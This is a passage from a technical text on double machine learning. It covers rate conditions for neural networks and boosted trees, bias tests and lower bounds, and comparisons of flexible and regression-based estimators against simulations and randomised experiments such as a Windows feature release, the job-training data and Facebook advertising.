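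Real networks differ from the ones in sieve theorems in other ways too. The network in Pichler and Hartig's large-sample simulation had about 5,450 weights for 1,000 observations, and they trained it for only 320 steps. Gradient descent may also reach different functions from different starting weights, as Breiman found with his small network. Even so, Pichler and Hartig's unregularised network estimated the linear effects with almost no bias. This result is encouraging, but it may not hold for other functions or larger samples, and a theorem about the best-fitting member of a slowly growing family does not explain it.

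The analyst does not have to train until the leftover sum is zero, because the orthogonal score estimates it and adds it back.

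## Guarantees when these models feed a debiased estimator

The guarantee for double machine learning assumes that the errors in the nuisance estimates shrink fast enough, for instance each faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Anyone who uses neural networks or boosted trees for these estimates needs a separate reason to believe that their errors shrink fast enough.

### Deep networks

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, gave such a reason for ordinary fully connected networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero. Suppose a nuisance function depends on $d$ continuous covariates and has $\beta$ bounded derivatives. If the depth grows like $\log n$ and the width suits $\beta$ and $d$, the network's mean squared error is at most of order

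$$n^{-\beta/(\beta+d)}\,(\log n)^8.$$

Ignoring the logarithm, the root mean squared error falls like $n^{-\beta/(2(\beta+d))}$, which is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ when $\beta > d$. So each nuisance function needs more bounded derivatives than there are continuous covariates. Covariates with only a few possible values do not count towards $d$. Farrell and colleagues also analyse a specially designed network that needs only $\beta > d/2$, because it nearly reaches the best rate any method can achieve for such functions. They regard that network as mainly of theoretical interest.

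| Continuous covariates | Derivatives needed, ordinary network | Derivatives needed, best possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 6 |
| 50 | 51 | 26 |

When both nuisance functions are this smooth and overlap holds, the orthogonal score gives valid large-sample intervals for the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment. The proof does not need cross-fitting, which Farrell and colleagues preferred to avoid because networks need a lot of data.

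The smoothness condition excludes functions with a kink, even with a single covariate, because they have only one bounded derivative. Pichler and Hartig's simulated outcome, which rose until $x$ reached 2 and then stayed flat, has such a kink, yet a network with one hidden neuron can reproduce it exactly. The theorem therefore shows that networks are accurate enough for very smooth functions, but it doesn't show how accurate they are for others.

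The bound's numerical value is also useless. With a million observations and $\beta = 2d$, the power of $n$ is 0.0001, but $(\log n)^8$ is about 1.3 billion. Only the rate is informative, and we can learn little from it about any particular sample size.

The theorem covers the network with the exact lowest loss in its class, but analysts usually have an early-stopped or penalised network. Farrell and colleagues call the theoretical role of regularisation unclear and do not analyse it. The right width also depends on $\beta$, which the analyst does not know, and Farrell and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how to choose the architecture or its tuning parameters optimally.

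### Boosted trees

None of the boosting theorems in the previous section proves a comparable rate for XGBoost as people normally use it.

Boulevard has a convergence rate, but it is too slow for this purpose. With the small leaves that its theorem requires, the standard error of a prediction just misses the condition when there is one confounder, and with five it shrinks only at the rate $n^{-1/12}$. At 10,000 observations, with all constants equal to 1, the product of two such errors is about 0.22, while the standard error of the effect estimate is 0.01.

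Larger leaves would improve prediction, but not enough. If all we know about a function is that its slopes are bounded, the best achievable error falls like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. (This is the rate behind the trillion observations needed for ten variables.) That is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only with one covariate. An analyst who uses XGBoost in double machine learning is therefore assuming that the functions are simpler than this worst case and that the algorithm exploits that simplicity to reduce its error fast enough.

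### Why the data cannot confirm the rate

The condition is about the distance between the predictions and the true conditional averages, but held-out error combines that distance with noise. A model that explains 30% of the outcome's variance might match the conditional averages exactly, with the other 70% being noise, or it might miss much of the variation that could be predicted.

An extreme example shows why more careful analysis does not help. Suppose $x$ is a continuous confounder and $w(x)$ is a function so jagged that its values at the sampled points look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The treatment is $D = w(x) + V$ and the outcome is $Y = w(x) + U$, where $V$ and $U$ are independent normal noise with variance 1. The treatment has no effect. No model can learn $w$ from 1,000 observations, so the best prediction is zero for everybody. The residuals are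 then $D$ and $Y$, and double machine learning gives an estimated effect of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03.

Suppose instead that $D$ is pure noise with variance 2, and that $Y = 0.5D$ plus noise with variance 1.5. The true effect is 0.5, so the estimate is right. The data look the same in both cases, so no test can distinguish them.

Nobody expects a real confounder to behave like $w$, but the analyst can rule it out only by assuming that the functions are smooth or simple, which is the assumption in question. Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2019) state the general result in *On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage*. If any covariate is continuous, no test can reliably detect excessive bias in every case, even with unlimited data, unless the analyst makes further assumptions. This problem does not arise when every confounder takes only a few values, because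 the analyst can compare people whose confounders are identical.

### A test that can only reject

It is still possible to catch some bad intervals. Liu and colleagues look for patterns that the two models left in their residuals. They take $k$ functions of the covariates, $z(x)$, and compute

$$\hat B_k = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} \tilde Y_i\; z(X_i)^\top\, \Omega^{-1} z(X_j)\;\tilde D_j,$$

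where $\Omega$ is the average of $z(X)z(X)^\top$. The expression between the residuals measures how similar two people's covariates are. If the models have missed nothing, one person's outcome residual is unrelated to a similar person's treatment residual, and the sum is close to zero. If both models missed the same pattern, similar people share it, and the sum estimates the part of the bias that the $k$ functions can capture. The analyst needs only the data and the fitted predictions, not the algorithms behind them.

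In one simulation, Liu and colleagues estimated the variance of the treatment that the confounders do not explain, which is the denominator of the double machine learning estimate. They used two covariates and 5,000 observations, with another 5,000 for training. They fitted the nuisance functions with kernel regression tuned by cross-validation, which converges at the best possible rate for the functions they simulated. The estimate was 0.229 too high, about 14 standard errors, and the nominal 90% interval did not contain the true value in any of 100 samples. Because the true variance was 1, this error alone would shrink an estimated effect by about a fifth.

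With only 64 functions, the test detected a bias of more than three quarters of a standard error in 99 of the 100 samples. The table shows the results of subtracting $\hat B_k$ from the estimate.

| Functions used | Remaining bias | Standard deviation | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.016 | 0% |
| 256 | 0.103 | 0.011 | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.067 | 0.019 | 4% |
| 4,096 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 46% |

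These results use the true $\Omega$. With an estimated $\Omega$, coverage at 4,096 functions reached 90%, but Liu and colleagues have no theory for that version.

The bias in this variance is an average of squared errors, so the part that the test misses can only add to it. The bias in the numerator of the effect estimate is an average of products, so the missed part could cancel the part that the test finds. For the numerator, the analyst can therefore reject the usual justification for the interval, that the product of the two root mean squared errors is small, without showing that the interval itself is bad. The cross-fitted trees in Cao's simulation are an example, because their large errors mostly cancelled.

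A rejection is strong evidence against an interval or its justification, but passing the test is much weaker evidence for them, because the bias may lie in patterns that the $k$ functions cannot represent.

### What "structure-agnostic" assumes

Whether a better estimator could remove the need for the rate condition depends on what the analyst is willing to assume. In the structure-agnostic setting, the analyst has two fitted models, one predicting the treatment and one predicting the outcome, and assumes only that each is within some average distance of the true function. Within that distance, the true functions can have any shape, so they need not be smooth and may depend on every variable.

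Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, proved that in this setting no estimator of the average covariance between treatment and outcome, given the confounders, can guarantee a mean squared error below a constant times

$$r_m^2\, r_\ell^2 + \frac1n,$$

where $r_m$ and $r_\ell$ bound the root mean squared errors of the two predictions. Multiplying the treatment and outcome residuals and averaging, as double machine learning does, already achieves this. With errors of 0.1 and 0.2 and 10,000 observations, the product is 0.02 and $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, so the nuisance errors set the limit.

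The proof uses a milder version of the jagged function. It adds many small upward and downward bumps to the two predictions, in patterns too fine to detect from the sample. Some patterns imply a large covariance and others a small one, so any estimator must be wrong for some of them.

*Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2024) extends this to the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment, both over everyone and over the people who received it. The bounds hold even if the analyst knows the distribution of the covariates, and even if the predictions are close to the truth for everyone, not just on average. For the average effect over everyone, knowing the untreated outcome function exactly would not help either. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends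 the theory to linear functionals, a class that includes the average slope.

These worst-case results show that double machine learning cannot be improved for every possible truth at once, but a particular estimate can be much better than the bound, as Cao's trees were. Analysts who know that the functions are smooth can also beat double machine learning with higher-order estimators, which subtract an estimate of the remaining bias, much as Liu and colleagues do.

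### Two ways past the limit

*It's Hard to Be Normal* (2025) shows that double machine learning has the best possible rate when the treatment is yes-or-no or when its random part is normally distributed. But for a continuous treatment whose random part is not normal and is independent of the confounders, the paper gives estimators that do better. A dose or a price might qualify, though independence is a strong requirement because it rules out random variation that is larger for some kinds of people than for others.

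The other exception comes from knowing more about how the predictions were made. A fitted model's error has two sources. Approximation error is the distance between the truth and the best member of the model family, and stochastic error comes from having too little data to find that best member. Write them as $a_\mu$ and $a_\pi$ for the outcome and treatment functions, and $s$ for the stochastic error of a family used for both. The bound for double machine learning is then $(a_\mu + s)(a_\pi + s)$. Gu (2026), in *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation*, constructs an estimator with the bound

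$$a_\mu a_\pi + s^2,$$

plus the usual $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose that $a_\mu = 0.01$, $a_\pi = 0.5$ and $s = 0.05$, so the family suits the outcome but not the treatment. Ignoring constants, the bound for double machine learning is 0.033 and the new one is 0.0075, against a standard error of 0.01 for 10,000 observations.

The estimator improves the weights on the outcome residuals by choosing them so that the weighted difference between *any* two members of the model family is close to zero. Whichever member the noise selected, its distance from the best member then has little influence on the estimated effect. This does not contradict the earlier lower bounds, because those take the predictions as given and ignore how they were produced, whereas Gu uses the model family they came from.

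The method requires a harder computation, in which the weights are optimized against the worst pair of models in the family, and its theory again assumes an exact best fit. It also changes how analysts should tune the outcome model. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation*, studied the case where no model can learn the treatment function. The best outcome model then has an approximation error about equal to the *square* of its stochastic error, whereas the best model for prediction makes the two equal. The outcome network should therefore be larger than the one that predicts best.

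For networks, this analysis also relaxes the smoothness condition. It assumes that the outcome function is built up from components with few inputs each, and the hardest component must have more derivatives than inputs, regardless of the total number of covariates. If the hardest component has twice as many derivatives as inputs, the product of width and depth should grow like $n^{1/6}$ instead of the $n^{1/10}$ that is best for prediction. With a million observations, these rates give about 10 and 4, ignoring constants and logarithms.

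### Wider intervals for slow models

An analyst can report an interval wide enough to allow for the bias instead of reducing it. Zheng, Bonvini and Guo (2026) do this in *Perturbed Double Machine Learning* by refitting the nuisance models many times.

1. Compute the ordinary double machine learning estimate.
2. Subtract simulated noise from the outcomes and treatments in the training data, refit both nuisance models, and compute a new estimate and interval. Repeat many times.
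3. Discard the repetitions whose estimates are too far from the ordinary one.
4. Report the union of the remaining intervals.

The nuisance models are inaccurate partly because they fitted the noise in their training data. Among many random draws, one should nearly cancel that noise and give models close to the truth. The analyst can't tell which draw that is, so they keep all the plausible ones.

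The resulting intervals are wider. Suppose the ordinary interval is 0.50 ± 0.02, and the retained estimates run from 0.46 to 0.54 with similar standard errors. The reported interval is then 0.44 to 0.56, three times as wide. The discarding step limits the widening. For the lasso, Zheng and colleagues prove that the intervals keep their coverage when the ordinary estimate converges more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. With a suitable cut-off, their expected length also shrinks at the best possible rate. Refitting also takes computing time, especially for neural networks.

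For other learners, there is only an informal argument and simulations. In simulations with additive models and XGBoost, the method kept its coverage where ordinary double machine learning did not, and its intervals were not excessively wide compared with a benchmark that used the actual bias and standard error. This is the most direct evidence here for boosted trees, but it concerns particular simulated functions. Cancelling noise also does not remove approximation error. An additive model that cannot represent an interaction will still miss it after every refit, so the proof's logic does not extend to the additive model in Cao's simulation.

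### Controls that an AI model has learned

Sometimes the confounders are in a text or an image. An online shop may charge different prices for different colours of the same cardigan, and colour also affects demand, but the colour may be visible only in the photograph. Researchers then control for an embedding, a list of numbers that an AI model produces from the text or image, which may leave out a confounder.

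Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, show that the bias from using an embedding in place of the full text or image is again an average of products of two errors. The first is how much the outcome prediction changes when the full text or image is used instead, and the second is how much the balancing weight changes (for a yes-or-no treatment, this is the inverse-probability weight in the orthogonal score). An embedding that keeps everything relevant to the treatment probability causes no bias, however poorly it predicts the outcome.

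With a fixed embedding, double machine learning gives a valid interval for the effect *adjusted for the embedding*. Whether this is also the causal effect depends on information the embedding discarded, and the analyst cannot check that from the embedding. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues therefore propose a sensitivity analysis, based on

$$\text{bias} = \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, S.$$

The data determine the scale $S$, but the analyst has to set limits on the other three factors. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining outcome variance that the discarded information would explain. $C_D^2$ is the relative increase in the average squared balancing weight. $\rho$, between −1 and 1, measures how closely the two errors move together. To judge plausible values, the analyst can leave out observed data, such as all the images, and see how large the factors become.

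Even small omissions can matter in large samples. If the effect is the same for everyone and the noise has constant variance, the standard error is $S/\sqrt n$, so the bias is $\rho C_Y C_D\sqrt n$ standard errors. Suppose the discarded information would explain 4% of the remaining outcome variance and raise the average squared weight by 4%. Then $C_Y$ and $C_D$ are both 0.2, and with 10,000 observations the bias could be as large as four standard errors.

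Another problem arises when researchers tune the embedding on the same data, by retraining the AI model, trying different prompts or choosing between models. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues give three solutions.

| Approach | What it requires or gives up |
|---|---|
| Tune within each cross-fitting fold, choosing from a fixed menu | the choice must settle on a stable representation fast enough |
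| Tune with a joint loss | the representation must converge, but at no particular rate |
| Select the representation on a held-out sample | no convergence needed, but the target depends on what was selected |

The held-out approach makes the weakest assumptions about the AI model, which is useful because nobody can easily verify that a large retrained model converges to anything. However, its estimates are less precise. If the analyst reserves a fifth of the data for tuning and estimates the effect on the rest, the standard error rises by a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.8} = 1.12$. Reserving half raises it by a factor of 1.41. The estimated effect is also adjusted for whichever representation the tuning sample selected, so the sensitivity analysis is still needed. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues illustrate the workflow with data on product demand. This kind of application shows that the method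 is usable, but not whether the intervals contain the true response to price.

### How much the correction helped networks in tests

Large-sample theory supports correcting a network's estimate, but the benefit is uneven in samples of ordinary size. In *A Free Lunch with Influence Functions?*, Vowels, Akbari and colleagues (2023) compared corrected and uncorrected estimates of the average effect on ten simulated benchmarks. Nine came from three data-generating processes, two modelled on cancer patients, with 500, 5,000 or 10,000 observations each. The tenth was a standard benchmark with 747 children. They combined several neural networks, boosted trees and regressions with different models of the treatment probability, then either left the estimate uncorrected or applied the one-step correction, the targeting step or a new multi-step version.

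On the cancer data with 500 observations, the uncorrected estimates and the multi-step version were the most likely to be among the most accurate. The one-step correction was close behind, and the targeting step did worse. Both became more competitive as the sample grew, and both did better than no correction on the benchmark with 747 children. Results on the remaining process were mixed. The choice of model for the treatment probability made little difference.

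A correction can increase the mean squared error in a small sample. Suppose it removes a bias of 0.05 and adds $4/n$ to the variance. With 500 observations, it removes 0.0025 from the mean squared error and adds 0.008. With 10,000, it adds only 0.0004, so it helps if the bias is still 0.05. Vowels and colleagues deliberately simulated poor overlap in the cancer data, which raises the correction's variance, so the correction would probably do better on data with good overlap.

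Their main comparisons also rank methods by squared error and don't compute coverage, so an uncorrected network can rank first with a stable but biased estimate.

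## Whether flexible models beat simple regression, in simulations and against experiments

Nobody can confirm from the data that flexible models are accurate enough for valid intervals, but ordinary regression is guaranteed to work only if its formula is right. The choice between them depends on how wrong regression formulas tend to be and how much data flexible models need to outperform regression.

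### Three thousand ways to generate the data

Rudolph, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *All models are wrong, but which are useful?*, drew their 3,000 data-generating mechanisms at random, which addresses the common complaint that researchers pick simulation set-ups that suit their own method. Each mechanism had a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, five yes-or-no confounders and one numerical confounder with 100 possible values. The mechanisms differed in the amount of confounding, the shape of the numerical confounder's influence, whether the effect varied between people, and whether the yes-or-no confounders interacted, up to three at a time. The researchers planned 250 data sets per mechanism at each of three sample sizes, but about a fifth did not meet the study's constraints, which left 1.77 million.

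They compared two conventional methods with two flexible ones. The conventional methods were logistic regression, used to predict everyone's outcome with and without treatment, and weighting by an estimated treatment probability. The flexible methods were a Bayesian model that adds up many small trees, used as a plug-in with no correction, and targeted learning with cross-fitting and a blend of several learners. The table gives the median coverage of the 95% intervals over mechanisms in which the effect was the same for everyone.

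| Interactions among confounders | Observations | Logistic regression | Weighting | Bayesian trees | Targeted learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 93% | 96% | 100% | 97% |
| None | 1,000 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 95% |
| Up to three-way | 100 | 89% | 91% | 99% | 96% |
| Up to three-way | 500 | 74% | 70% | 98% | 94% |
| Up to three-way | 1,000 | 55% | 47% | 98% | 94% |

Regression was competitive with the flexible methods only in the simplest mechanisms. With 100 observations and no interactions, its bias was similar to that of targeted learning and smaller than that of the Bayesian trees. Even then, the trees had the lowest mean squared error because their estimates varied least. The flexible methods' advantage was largest with 500 or 1,000 observations and complex mechanisms. With 1,000 observations, three-way interactions and effects that varied between people, logistic regression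 was biased by more than 10 percentage points in 11% of mechanisms, and weighting in 13%. Neither flexible method had a bias that large in any mechanism.

A constant bias is enough to explain why regression's coverage falls as the sample grows, because the standard error shrinks while the bias does not. A bias of 1.83 standard errors at 1,000 observations is 1.30 at 500 and 0.58 at 100, which gives coverage of 55%, 75% and 91%, close to the medians in the table. Regression's coverage also varied widely across mechanisms. At 1,000 observations with three-way interactions, it was at least 93% in a quarter of the mechanisms and at most 3% in another quarter.

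The Bayesian trees needed no correction, which is encouraging for reading effects directly off a fitted model, as Pichler and Hartig do. The trees' intervals were wider than necessary, but that is safer than being too narrow. Targeted learning did need its cross-fitting, since without it coverage at 100 observations was between 76% and 83%.

There are two reasons not to generalise too far. First, six confounders are few enough for flexible models to learn their interactions from 1,000 observations, and Rudolph and colleagues accept that their conclusions might differ in more complex settings. Second, their regressions included no interactions between confounders. They say, fairly, that most applied researchers do the same, but a careful analyst could have specified a better regression.

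### Where regression wins

When the regression formula is right, flexible models can make results substantially worse. Xu, Ma and Xiang (2026), in *Analytical and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Double Machine Learning*, tested several learners in double machine learning with a continuous treatment. They simulated 500 data sets for each set-up, except the one with 60 inputs, which had 300. Each cell gives the coverage of the standard 95% interval with 1,000 observations and then with 3,000.

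| Set-up | True effect | Linear regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.6 | 93%, 95% | 79%, 59% | 62%, 54% | 89%, 94% |
| Curves and interactions | 0.6 | 3%, 0% | 96%, 98% | 94%, 81% | 96%, 89% |
| Curves and interactions | 5 | 3%, 0% | 87%, 75% | 17%, 0% | 19%, 9% |
| Same, with 60 inputs | 5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 92%, 19% | 0%, 0% |

In the linear set-up, which is an easy problem, the tuned boosted trees had a bias of 0.054 at 1,000 observations and 0.036 at 3,000. The bias shrank roughly like $n^{-0.37}$, more slowly than the standard error, so it grew from 1.6 to 1.9 standard errors.

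A larger effect $\theta$ makes the outcome model in double machine learning harder to fit, because the model leaves out the treatment and the noise in its data is therefore $\theta V + U$. If $U$ and $V$ both have variance 1, the noise has variance 1.4 when the effect is 0.6 and 26 when it is 5. Linear regression's bias stayed at 0.21 in both cases, because its errors in the two nuisance functions exactly offset each other as $\theta$ changes. An analyst could subtract a preliminary estimate of the effect, multiplied by the treatment, from the outcome and then estimate the small effect that remains. That should help the trees and networks, but Xu and colleagues did not try it.

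No learner was best in every set-up. The random forest was the most reliable until the set-up with 60 inputs, where only the boosted trees came close to the truth, and only at the smaller sample size. In contrast, *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (Fuhr, Berens and Papies, 2024) found that boosted trees performed well across a broad range of simulations and recommends them as the default. It also found that the lasso is biased when confounding is nonlinear, unless the analyst adds the right transformations by hand. The lasso was among the most popular choices in the 36 published applications the paper reviewed, 27 of which tried only one learner.

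Flexible models can also give less precise estimates. When Ahrens and colleagues estimated the effect of hospital admission on medical spending, the double machine learning estimate for one of the periods before admission was much less precise than the parametric one. They take this as a sign of how much the parametric estimate's precision depended on its formula, and advise researchers not to trust the narrower confidence interval unless they can defend the formula on economic grounds.

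These disagreements are hard to settle on real data when the true effect is unknown, as it is in Xu and colleagues' study of how much each step on a nine-point rurality scale raises the obesity rate in 2,999 American counties. They got 0.06 percentage points with linear regression, 0.09 with a random forest and 0.36 with a neural network, whose interval excluded the other two estimates.

### A Windows feature released in two ways

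A randomised experiment can supply the true value of an effect if there are also observational data on the same treatment. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) uses both kinds of data from Microsoft, where Young and Dillon work. In the first two weeks of December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices. Users could already turn the feature on themselves, and in a separate sample of 445,286 devices, 4.5% had done so. Microsoft withheld what the feature does so that it could release the data.

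The volunteers were not typical users. Their devices were in use for about 54 hours over the two weeks, compared with 38 for the others, and 69% of them were in the "highly engaged" group, compared with 45% of the others. The analysts could adjust for usage, region, manufacturer, technical specifications and the kind of work the device did. They looked at a general measure of performance that the feature was not meant to change and a yes-or-no measure that it was built to change.

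For general performance, the observational estimates came very close to the experiment. Young and Dillon trimmed both samples, dropping devices whose estimated chance of adoption was below 2.6%. This removed a third of the observational sample, nearly all non-adopters. They then used the orthogonal score, or doubly robust estimator, with boosted trees tuned for prediction and averaged over 50 fits. The table shows the estimated effects, with standard errors in parentheses.

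| Sample | Raw difference in means | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, all devices | 0.43 (0.07) | 0.21 (0.06) |
| Experiment, trimmed | 0.31 (0.08) | 0.21 (0.08) |
| Volunteers, all devices | 1.21 (0.06) | 0.25 (0.06) |
| Volunteers, trimmed | 0.55 (0.06) | 0.21 (0.06) |

This success did not require flexible models. In the trimmed sample, the intervals of all five estimators, including plain linear regression, contained the benchmark. Without trimming, only the doubly robust interval did. The benchmark's own 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.36, which is too wide to distinguish methods that give broadly similar answers.

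Young and Dillon don't discuss a weakness in their experiment. They call it balanced because the treated and untreated devices differ little when measured in standard deviations. But 49.5% of the treated devices were highly engaged, compared with 44.9% of the untreated ones, and with about 11,500 treated devices that gap is ten standard errors, too large to be chance. Perhaps the feature reached only devices that were switched on during the test. This would explain why adjustment halves the raw difference even in the experiment, when it should barely change it. The experimental benchmark is therefore itself an adjusted estimate, and it relies on the same measured confounders as the estimate from volunteers. Still, selection was much stronger among the volunteers, and adjustment removed nearly all of it.

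### What happened without tuning

Young and Dillon then repeated the doubly robust estimate with nine versions of the nuisance models. Models that predicted held-out data better generally gave estimates closer to the experimental result. Tuned boosted trees explained about 13% of the variance in the outcome, linear regression about 10%, and a random forest with default settings 6%. The models that predicted worst gave estimates no closer to the experimental result than the raw difference in means.

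The default forest did much worse. Its estimate was −55, with a standard error of 84, because some of its predicted adoption probabilities were extreme. A device that adopted with a predicted probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000. If its outcome is 8 units (about one standard deviation) from its predicted outcome, that device alone moves the average over 304,651 devices by 0.026, an eighth of the true effect.

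This supports tuning for prediction, which also did better than not tuning in the simulations of Bach and colleagues. But boosted trees with default settings predicted almost as well as tuned ones here, which Young and Dillon attribute to luck. Their results also do not show that the model that predicts best estimates the effect best, since the leading models' estimates were all well within the benchmark's margin of error.

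Averaging over 50 fits mattered less. Single fits with different random splits gave noticeably different estimates, but the differences were smaller than the standard error.

### The outcome that every method got wrong

For the targeted outcome, the same five estimators all missed by a wide margin. In the experiment, the feature lowered the probability of the outcome by 43 percentage points. The best of the estimators estimated a fall of 54 points, barely distinguishable from the raw difference.

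Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder. The measured variables barely predicted this outcome, so better models could not help. Among adopters, their best model had an AUC of 0.54, meaning it would rank a device with the outcome above one without it 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Microsoft's standard list of device characteristics probably covers what drives general performance but omits what drives this particular measure.

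A common sensitivity check made the wrong estimate look more robust than the right one. It uses the bias formula from the discussion of embeddings to find how strong an omitted confounder must be to bring an estimate to zero. With the correlation $\rho$ set at 0.5, the confounder would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the treatment for the targeted outcome, where the estimate was wrong. For general performance, where the estimate was right, 1.3% would be enough, and a confounder as strong as device usage would reach that.

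This is because the check tests whether the effect could be zero. The feature changed the targeted outcome by 3.6 standard deviations and general performance by 0.03, so only a very strong omitted confounder could explain away the first effect, while a very weak one could explain away the second. By a scaled version of the same formula, a confounder that accounts for about 15% of the remaining variation would explain the 11-point error in the first effect (43 versus 54 points). Young and Dillon advise analysts to test the estimate against values that matter for the decision, such as the size of effect that would justify the cost, and to look at how well the confounders predict the outcome.

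Even 15% is a lot, though, at about nine times the strength of device usage, the strongest measured confounder. Another calculation raises the same doubt. About 45% of adopters had the outcome. If the feature lowered their probability by 43 points, about 88% would have had the outcome without it, compared with 98.6% of the devices that didn't have the feature. The share lacking the outcome would then have to be eight times as high among adopters for reasons unrelated to the feature.

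The effect may have been larger for volunteers. They chose the feature, and some had probably been using it for months, whereas the devices in the experiment had it for two weeks. The experiment also excluded everyone who had already opted in, so it did not measure the feature's effect on them. If the effect was larger for volunteers, 54 points might be close to the correct effect on adopters, and the mistake would be applying it to everyone else. Either way, the data lack the variable that distinguishes volunteers from other people, and using a more flexible model would not add it.

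A model fitted to the observational data on the volunteers ranked groups of devices by effect size in the same order as the experiment. The fall measured in the experiment was 46 points in the most affected group and 23 in the least affected, while the observational estimates were 56 and 41. A company could therefore have used the model to find which devices the feature affects most, but not to measure the size of the effect.

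### Job training and overlap

The best-known test of this kind dates from 1986 and uses data from the National Supported Work programme. In the 1970s, the programme gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of work training, and its evaluation assigned places by lottery. The economist Robert LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from two national surveys and found that the regressions of the day mostly could not recover the experimental result. In the experiment, training raised men's yearly earnings by about 886 dollars, while many of the survey-based estimates were large and negative.

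The surveys contained few people like the trainees. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that men in the experiment had earned about 3,000 dollars on average in 1975, while men in the two surveys had earned 14,000 and 19,000. Researchers using the surveys therefore have to predict what low earners would have earned without the training from data on people who earned several times as much.

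Flexible models are poor at predicting outside the range of their data. Suppose that every untreated man earned at least 10,000 dollars before the programme, and that without training, later earnings are 2,000 dollars plus 80% of earlier earnings. For a trainee who earned 3,000 before the programme, a linear regression predicts 4,400 without training. A regression tree groups him with the lowest-earning untreated men and predicts about 10,000. If he earns 5,000 after training, the regression puts the effect of training at +600 and the tree at −5,000. The regression is right only because the same line happens to hold below 10,000, which can't be checked with these data.

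Imbens and Xu re-analysed a widely used subset of the data, with 185 trained men, using ten methods, including regression, matching, double machine learning and forests. With one of the surveys as the comparison group, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After they trimmed the samples to people with comparable characteristics, the estimates were much closer together. They conclude that when overlap is poor, trimming often matters more than the choice of method, and the Windows data support this.

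Trimming also reduces precision less than one might expect. Cutting the larger survey from 15,922 men to the 185 most comparable raises the standard error of a simple comparison by only about 40%, because the small number of trainees already limits the precision. But the estimate then applies only to the people who remain, and if the effect varies from person to person, it may differ from the effect on everybody.

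Different methods could agree and still be wrong. With the larger survey, the trimmed estimates centred on the experimental result of 1,911 dollars. With the other survey, they were all negative while the experimental result was 306 dollars, although the standard errors were too large to rule out chance. In LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the modern estimates agreed with one another, but they were negative and therefore wrong.

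Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test that treated 1975 earnings as the outcome, although training came later and could not have changed them. The experimental data correctly showed no effect, but every method that used the survey data found a large negative one, before and after trimming. This may be because 1975 earnings are an essential confounder, which the main analysis adjusts for and the placebo test cannot, or because trainees differed from the people surveyed in ways nobody measured. The test cannot show which explanation is right, but it removes the reason for trusting the estimates that came out right.

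### Errors that flexibility cures

The example in which the treatment and the outcome both follow $L^2$ can show how a wrong formula and a missing confounder combine. Add a hidden variable $H$ with variance 1, so that

$$D = L^2 + H + V, \qquad Y = L^2 + bH + U.$$

The treatment again has no effect. A linear regression on $D$ and $L$ accounts for neither the curve nor the hidden variable, and it gives an estimated effect of $(2+b)/4$. A flexible model learns the curve and gives an estimate of $b/2$.

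| Influence of the hidden variable on the outcome, $b$ | Linear regression | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0 | −1.00 |

When the hidden variable does not affect the outcome, the flexible model removes all of the error. When $b$ is 1, it removes only the error due to the curve, and more data does not remove the rest. In the last row, the regression's two errors cancel, so correcting only one makes the estimate worse. A flexible model is still the better choice, since nobody can count on errors cancelling, but an estimate that happens to match an experiment is weak evidence that its method works.

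*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) is the largest test of what happens when confounders are missing. It used 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook to check whether comparing users who saw an advert with eligible users who did not gave the same answers. The researchers had more than 5,000 variables about each user and used deep neural networks inside double machine learning. In the experiments, the typical campaign raised purchases and similar outcomes by 5%, and page views and similar outcomes by 29%. Double machine learning estimated these increases at 24% and 83%. Matching users on their estimated probability of seeing the advert was further off, at 64% and 173%.

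In this case, we know what information is missing. Facebook decides who sees an advert through an auction that depends partly on how likely each user is to respond at that moment, and it does not normally keep the auction records. Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Both methods did better for campaigns aimed at a broad public than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser.

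A few well-chosen variables can be more useful than thousands of others. Imbens and Xu also re-analysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that researchers had used to study how prize size affects later earnings. Winners of large and small prizes differed beforehand, probably because some had bought more tickets or were more willing to answer the survey. But the survey recorded earnings in each of the six years before the win, and those data passed the placebo test.
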